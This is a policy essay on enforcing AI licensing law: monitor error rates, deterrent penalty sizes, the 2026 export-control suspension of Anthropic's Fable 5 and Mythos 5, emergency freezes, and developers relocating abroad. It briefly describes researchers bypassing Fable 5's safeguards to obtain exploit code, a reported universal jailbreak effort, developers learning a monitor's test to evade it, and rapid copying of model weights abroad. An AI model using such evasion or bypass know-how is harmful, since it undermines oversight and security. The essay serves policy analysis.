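Technical evidence often has an innocent explanation. For example, a monitor might check 1,000 training runs, 100 of which break the rules. If its test flags 90% of the breaches and 5% of the lawful runs, it raises 90 true alarms and 45 false ones. A flagged run then has a 67% chance of being a breach, which might justify a fine but not a prison sentence.

If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 81 breaches and two lawful runs would fail both tests. The chance that a run failing both is a breach would rise to 97%.

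A developer could argue that a discrepancy was within normal error, or that the rule didn't cover the work. It could also demand to see how the monitor's test works, which would help it evade the test next time. A judge could let an independent expert examine the test in confidence instead.

Legislators can avoid many of these disputes by punishing failures that are easy to prove. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the grounds for fines under California's SB 53: failing to publish a required document, making a materially false statement about compliance, and failing to report an incident. The state attorney general can prove a missing document or late report from the dates alone. A licence could similarly make it a breach for the developer to lose training logs or fail to explain a discrepancy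 within ten days.

### How large a penalty has to be

The deterrence condition from the inspection game also gives the smallest penalty that works. If the company loses its gain g when the monitor detects the breach, and D is the overall chance of detection, the added penalty F must satisfy

F ≥ g × (1 − D) / D.

If a company gains $1 billion from a breach and must give it up when caught, deterring the breach requires an added penalty of at least $1 billion if the chance of detection is 50%, and at least $9 billion if it is 10%. If the company could keep the gain, those figures would rise to $2 billion and $10 billion.

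The next table applies the condition to penalties in existing laws and bills, again assuming that the company gains $1 billion from the breach and loses it if caught.

| Penalty | Assumption | Amount | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: up to $1 million per violation | One violation | $1 million | 99.9% |
| EU AI Act: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 40% |
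| The same rule | Almost no turnover | About $17 million | 98% |
| S. 2938: at least $1 million a day | 100 days at the minimum | $100 million | 91% |

California's fines are far too small to deter a breach on this scale. If the chance of detection is 50%, a company would have to commit 1,000 separate violations before the fines matched the gain. The fines are better suited to late paperwork, which gains a company little.

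The maximum European fine rises with a company's sales, so it is weak against a well-funded laboratory that sells little. A legislature could instead set the maximum at the cost of the company's largest training run, but for a run of 10^26 operations that would be only about $140 million at compute rental prices.

The daily fine in Senator Hawley's S. 2938 is a minimum with no upper limit, according to congress.wiki. It works best against a company that is openly defying the law, because the total owed grows until the company obeys. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set fines of up to $2 million a day, and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A model with yearly sales of $10 billion brings in about $27 million a day. The $20 million fine would probably exceed the daily profit on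 those sales, but the $2 million fine might not.

Prison terms affect the people who make the decisions. An executive who owns 1% of a company gains about $10 million from a breach worth $1 billion, and might not risk many years in prison for that, even if the chance of detection were low. The Sanders-Casar bill allows up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an article hostile to the bill, Heffernan says it covers AI company staff who make policy and act recklessly. Prosecutors would therefore not have to prove intent, but they would have to show which executives knew about the risk and ignored it. They have more to prove in export-control cases, where a Justice Department court filing describes the offence as a wilful violation.

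Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a company could also lose its charter and forfeit its assets. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If the company were sure to lose all of that once caught, about a 0.1% chance of being caught would be enough to deter a breach that would gain it $1 billion. But if its managers thought a court had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of imposing that penalty, the threat would deter them no more than a guaranteed fine of just under $1 billion on being caught.

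### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to help them defend against cyberattacks. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

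The order gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, so this case shows that a cloud provider may report a problem despite a conflict of interest. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault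 or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both his account and Anthropic's much milder description of the fault.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, without public notice, that it now needs an export licence. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Congress has exempted export controls from the usual notice rules and most ordinary court review.

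The department's legal authority for the order is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from countries such as China and Russia, but applied the order to all foreigners. It is also unclear whether someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export, since they never see the model's parameters. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the export rules let a company give a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

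According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives said in an open letter that the threat was overstated.

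Some evidence also supported the government's side. A researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote on 9 June that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a method of unlocking many kinds of harmful behaviour at once (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration revealed nothing special, but they are not good evidence that a better attack would have been harmless.

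**Restoration.** On 26 June, the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government computing power for tests and early access to important new models. Anthropic says that researchers at the US testing centre, CAISI, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did find the old safeguards that strong, the suspension is hard to justify on technical grounds.

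The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane points out that the department gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

**Criticism.** Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing system that acted only after release. Critics also suspected that the June order was revenge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This makes it less likely that they were only punishing Anthropic, although Anthropic received an order rather than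 a request.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent the department 12 questions. They asked what evidence it had used, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first, and what would end the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A licensing law could settle such matters before anyone issued an order. As of mid-October, the administration had still not published its framework for AI models (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

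The government took Anthropic's best models away from the public within hours, even though it had less technical skill than the company. It could do this because Anthropic's staff, money and business were subject to American courts. Compliance was also easy to check, since anyone with an account could see that the models were unavailable. But the order didn't stop Anthropic's American employees from using or improving the models, and a ban on that work would have been much harder to check.

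Greater skill would have helped officials decide whether to act. Because they lacked it, they depended on Amazon's report and could not easily refute Anthropic's reply, but they still had the power to enforce their decision. A government could use the same power to punish a critic on equally thin evidence.

### Acting before the model leaves

A connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. A company could send six complete copies abroad in 90 minutes, and about 1,600 in the 15 days that SB 53 allows for reporting most serious incidents. A regulator that acts after the transfer can still punish the company, but it can't bring the copies back.

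A monitor could avoid this delay by ordering a freeze before it proves a breach. A freeze would stop the suspect work, block large outgoing transfers and preserve the model and its logs as evidence. For a model that earns $27 million a day, a mistaken three-day freeze would cost about $80 million in sales. Even a 1% chance of preventing $50 billion of damage would justify that cost. Permanently withdrawing a licence does far more harm if officials are wrong, so it should require much stronger proof.

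The AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in late November, would set up a similar procedure:

1. After an incident, the homeland security secretary could order the company to slow down or shut off a system.
2. The company would preserve the model's parameters and confirm that it had obeyed. Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have officials check this through audits, remote data or inspections.
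3. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary five days to answer.
4. The company could then seek court review within 60 days, according to PolicyRisk.

The bill has a large gap because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the Hugging Face attack began inside a test with an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not have applied.

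According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic's draft bill would require a federal judge in Washington, DC, to approve a block. This would prevent another order like the one in June, but a company might copy the model while the judge read the evidence. A law could let the monitor impose an immediate freeze that lapses after three days unless a judge extends it.

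### Customers who can't do without the model

The more people rely on a developer, the harder it is for a government to carry out a threat to close it. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use the model the government ordered it to withdraw. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to undo the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company described Fable 5 as "integral to building and operating its platform". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models also weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities.

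The government had its own reasons to end the suspension quickly. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, and federal agencies were among the first users to get Mythos 5 back. A company that sees this dependence may conclude that officials would never withdraw its licence for long.

Officials could make the threat more credible by directing it at the company's next model, which nobody relies on yet. They could refuse permission for new training and leave approved models running. The June order was less disruptive because it left Anthropic's older models available. Hospitals, banks and government agencies could also keep contracts with a second supplier and regularly test whether they can switch.

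If the company had to close, the law could treat it like a failed bank, where an official receiver takes control and keeps customers' accounts working. A receiver for an AI company could run its approved models and stop all other work. But the receiver would need many of the company's engineers, some of whom might have taken part in the breach.

When a developer depends on the government, officials also have milder ways to apply pressure. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Instead of switching off a model, a government could withhold contracts from a company that broke its licence. Without clear rules, it could also withhold them from a company that had complied but displeased officials.

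### Moving abroad

A developer could respond to strict penalties by leaving the country. It can send a finished model abroad in minutes, but 29,000 chips and a 40-megawatt power supply are much harder to move, and the government can refuse to license the chips for export. The government therefore has the most leverage over a developer that still needs to train large models.

Export controls could also cover a model's parameters. Rozenshtein thinks this would fit the law much better than controlling access to the model, because the parameters are the actual technology. But in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have put them on the control list. Officials would have to restore that rule or rely on another letter to a single company.

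A small country has much less power over a foreign developer than a large bloc does. Suppose a company has an annual turnover of $50 billion and makes 2% of its sales, or $1 billion, in one country. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.5 billion, so the company might prefer to leave that market. A bloc that accounted for 20% of its sales could impose the same fine with much less risk of losing the company. Even if a developer left, some residents could probably still reach its models through a foreign internet connection.

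Executives who move abroad can still face criminal charges, but most extradition treaties apply only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. A government that wanted to attract AI companies could decline to make unlicensed training a crime. Executives in that country would then be safe from extradition, though they might be arrested if they travelled elsewhere.

A country's orders also can't control what foreign competitors offer. One of the eight models that matched Fable 5's exploit demonstration was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. American officials could switch off Fable 5 worldwide, but they could not make Moonshot withdraw Kimi K2.7.
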